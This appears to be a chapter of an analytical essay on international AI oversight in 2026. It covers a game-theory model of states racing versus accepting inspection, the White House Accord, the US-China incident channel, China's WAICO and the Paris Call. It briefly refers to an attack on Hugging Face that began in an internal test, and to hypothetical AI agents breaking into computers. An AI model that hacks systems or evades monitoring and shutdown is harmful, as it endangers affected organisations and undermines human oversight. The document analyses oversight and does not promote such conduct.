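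Other countries have some leverage. A Dutch company, for example, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But several of these countries are using their leverage to help Washington. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, India and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting the supply chains behind AI, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The Financial Times reported that the Netherlands would probably sign a week later. So the Trump administration, which rejects international governance of AI, will still sign international agreements that strengthen its position.

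### Why each side might refuse

Suppose two leading states each choose whether to accept oversight or to race. The payoffs are the same invented numbers used in the veil of uncertainty example. Winning the race is worth 10, losing it costs 6, and each state gains 3 if both accept oversight. If both race at even odds, each has an expected payoff of 2. If only one races, it wins. The table gives the payoff to one state under three sets of conditions.

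| This state | Its rival | No checks | Inspectors catch 90% of cheats | Racing may cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Accepts | 10 | 2.8 | −1 |
| Accepts | Races | −6 | 1.2 | −15.4 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 2 | −18.4 |

Without checks, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival holds back, a state expects a payoff of 10 from racing and 3 from holding back. If its rival races, it expects 2 from racing and −6 from holding back. Both states therefore race and expect 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if neither raced.

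The column on inspectors assumes that a state caught cheating gains no lead, because its rival starts racing too and both expect 2. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *v*, cheating is worth

2*v* + 10(1 − *v*) = 10 − 8*v*,

which is less than 3 only if *v* is above 0.875. Inspectors would have to be very good. A penalty would help. If other countries withheld chips or trade worth 3 units from a cheat, a *v* of about 0.64 would be enough, though few countries could impose such a penalty on the United States or China.

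Even with good inspectors, a state whose rival is racing gets a higher payoff from racing (2) than from accepting oversight (1.2). So each state will accept oversight if it expects the other to, and will race if it expects the other to race.

In the last column, each state that races adds a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which both states lose 100. A lone racer's expected payoff is −1, the same as the sure winner's in the earlier example. If both race, each can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 100, or −18.4. Accepting oversight is now the better choice whatever the rival does, even without inspectors, because the danger a second racer adds outweighs its chance of winning.

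Whether states accept oversight depends on how great they believe the danger is. With these numbers, a state will accept regardless of what its rival does only if it thinks each racer adds a risk of more than about 7 per cent. A state that thinks the risk is 2 per cent will race even if its rival has accepted. If only one government is afraid, it will accept and the other will take the lead, so the frightened government has a strong reason to share its evidence with its rival.

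The game leaves out a lot. For example, governments deal with each other repeatedly and can misread each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that in 2024 a US government commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. A Chinese official who read the recommendation could reasonably expect the United States to race, whatever its diplomats said, and conclude that China should race too.

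### The White House Accord

President Trump has so far preferred promises from companies. On 29 September 2026 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is his name for AI, with six of them. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the people who signed for the companies as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Each company promised to:

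- monitor its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure they do not hack into other systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator check them as well;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

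The accord has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet to set standards themselves, and each can apparently choose who audits it. The four promises include no duty to publish what the auditor finds or to stop work if the findings are bad. Companies also hire their own auditors for financial audits, but the law sets the accounting rules and punishes false accounts.

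*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". But the accord also accepts that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). If Congress did that and set standards for the auditors, the third promise could become a serious outside check.

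On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who will coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) quotes its purpose as making sure "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", so it seems unlikely to act as an inspectorate. The law firm also notes that in June Trump ordered a scheme under which the government can examine frontier models before release, though that scheme is voluntary too.

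### Washington and Beijing

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September and agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which differ slightly. The White House described a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" whose next exchange would come by November, while China's State Council described an "AI Dialogue" that would meet in November. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, noted that the American announcement did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify its use or what information each side would share.

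In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious one must be before they tell the other side. Kyle Chan of Brookings, also interviewed, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

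It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had described the channel in a speech as still being set up. He said he expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in AI's military decisions, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Neither report describes a session of the dialogue.

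The US-China understanding on military AI is a weak commitment. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put it in a written statement after the talks. In 2024, the White House published an understanding between Xi and President Biden that people would control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers far more weapons, but neither side has said how it would check the other.

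In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the Trump administration restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips. Trump also told the Asia-Pacific summit there that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", although Fox News reported that he said he and Xi both wanted regulations. Both statements could be true if he meant national rules. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. That belief makes racing attractive in the game.

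### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has proposed its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang announced it in Shanghai in July 2025, along with a 13-point plan for governing AI. Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, still described it as a proposed body in June 2026, when it had no official list of members.

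China says WAICO would respect sovereignty, promote development, keep AI safe and controllable, and help countries that AI has left behind. Any state could join without showing that it shares the other members' values. The Global Partnership on AI, launched in 2020 by mostly rich countries, instead defines itself by human rights and democratic values.

Guey and colleagues compared 15 international AI bodies and agreements. They scored each on how much it stresses sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracted a score for how much it stresses rights and safety. WAICO scored 2, the UN's Panel and Dialogue 0, and the EU AI Act −2. They conclude that no working institution combines WAICO's open membership with its priorities. This conclusion is somewhat generous to WAICO, because UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is also open to every state and scored 1. They also scored WAICO on a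 founding statement, while several of the others are negotiated legal texts, which tend to be more specific.

Critics read WAICO as a way to spread Chinese influence. The paper from Tsinghua partly supports this reading. It describes WAICO as an example of dissatisfied states founding new bodies to contest the rules of old ones, and as a reflection of China's long-standing wish to make rules for AI rather than accept other people's. This is compatible with China's account, since a country can offer real help in order to gain influence, as the United States did with Intelsat. The functions Guey and colleagues describe do not include inspecting members' models. This matters more for oversight than China's motives do, because China could found and host WAICO without accepting any check on its own developers.

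### The Paris Call

On 9 November President Macron brought together about 50 heads of government, company leaders and researchers, some by video, and they agreed on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The lists of signatories differ because the text stayed open for signature. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. Two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

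Stanciuc (2026) reported on 10 November, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the call, though Bessent took part in the discussions. The two governments whose consent matters most had therefore not accepted even a non-binding text.

Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. Covering internal use matters because the attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test. Developers made a looser promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. All the signatories will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on serious incidents would help, but they did not commit to creating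 one.

The wording on verification may have been sensitive. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) both list verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian copy omits the word.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call lacks enforcement power. Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* (2026) points out that it has no sanctions, no binding deadlines and no international authority that could order a company to stop. The French presidency presented it as the first declaration to combine companies' commitments in this way, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). But companies had already made safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, which the Call cites, and Google and Meta did sign those.

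### What the companies have bound themselves to

Amodei made his September call for a slowdown in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Stokel-Walker reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea, but that none of them helped work out the details. Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators straight away and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026).

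These people may be sincere even if they continue to race. Much like either state in the game, a company that wants everyone to slow down may still lose by slowing down alone. Unlike the states, companies have governments above them that could bind all domestic rivals at once, which is a respectable reason to ask for regulation. They may also need a government's permission to slow down together, because competition law can forbid rivals to agree on how fast they release new products.

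But a slowdown would also suit companies that are already ahead, and public warnings about a product's power can help sell it. The sacrifices companies have made are therefore better evidence than their statements of whether they will accept oversight. Anthropic lost sales when it limited access to Claude Mythos, and evaluators inside a company may find things it would rather keep quiet. OpenAI's record is more mixed. Altman supports pacing frontier AI development, while Brockman, who signed the White House Accord for the company, has backed a political network that wants light regulation.

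Meta accepts audits but has put more weight on speed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Zuckerberg writing in August about the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". He later called the Accord "a significant positive step". On 22 November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in an essay that people would struggle to keep control of a vastly more capable superintelligence, but the essay does not commit Meta to anything.

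Nvidia gave up little by signing the Accord. The Accord covers training and deploying frontier models, and Nvidia's main business is selling chips to the companies that do this. A general slowdown would cost it more. Huang, who signed for Nvidia, stepped down as chief executive in November, and his successor may feel less bound by a promise with no legal force.

Some executives want both more caution and more sales. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the Bridgetown summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but also that it needed to spread faster, especially in the global South. He may well believe both, and most of these executives are probably at least partly sincere, but so far their companies have mainly accepted limits that burden them little. The main exception is the promise to admit outside evaluators, and its value will depend on what the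 evaluators are allowed to see and publish.

### When holders have accepted outside checks

Companies have accepted a few outside checks, on very different terms.

| Check | Who carries it out | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | An auditor working with the company | The company's board committee sees to repairs |
| Paris Call | Independent evaluators, where appropriate | Not specified |
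| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack | METR, with OpenAI's cooperation | Publication |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Fines, or limits on access to the European market |

The European check is the strongest, and the only one that companies cannot simply decline. They tolerate it because they want to sell in Europe. Other large markets could set similar conditions, and small ones could do so together. Such conditions work less well on a laboratory that sells nothing, and they give regulators no direct power over a government's own projects.

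OpenAI let outsiders study the Hugging Face attack after the victim had already made it public. By then, silence would have looked bad, and an independent report could help restore trust. Companies may be less willing to open their records when an incident harms nobody outside the company, even though regulators could learn just as much from such an incident.

States and companies also seem more willing to accept oversight when their rivals accept it at the same time. All six companies signed the White House Accord on the same day, so none gave the others an advantage. But agreements that all rivals can accept at once tend to require little of any of them.

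The two governments have accepted less oversight than the companies have. They have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but neither has agreed to let inspectors from the other country, or from anywhere else, into a data centre. They have cooperated most where an accident in one country could harm the other and where cooperating reveals few secrets. The incident channel meets both conditions. If both governments required their companies to report serious incidents, as Triolo suggests they must, each would have information to share and would gradually learn whether the other's warnings were honest.
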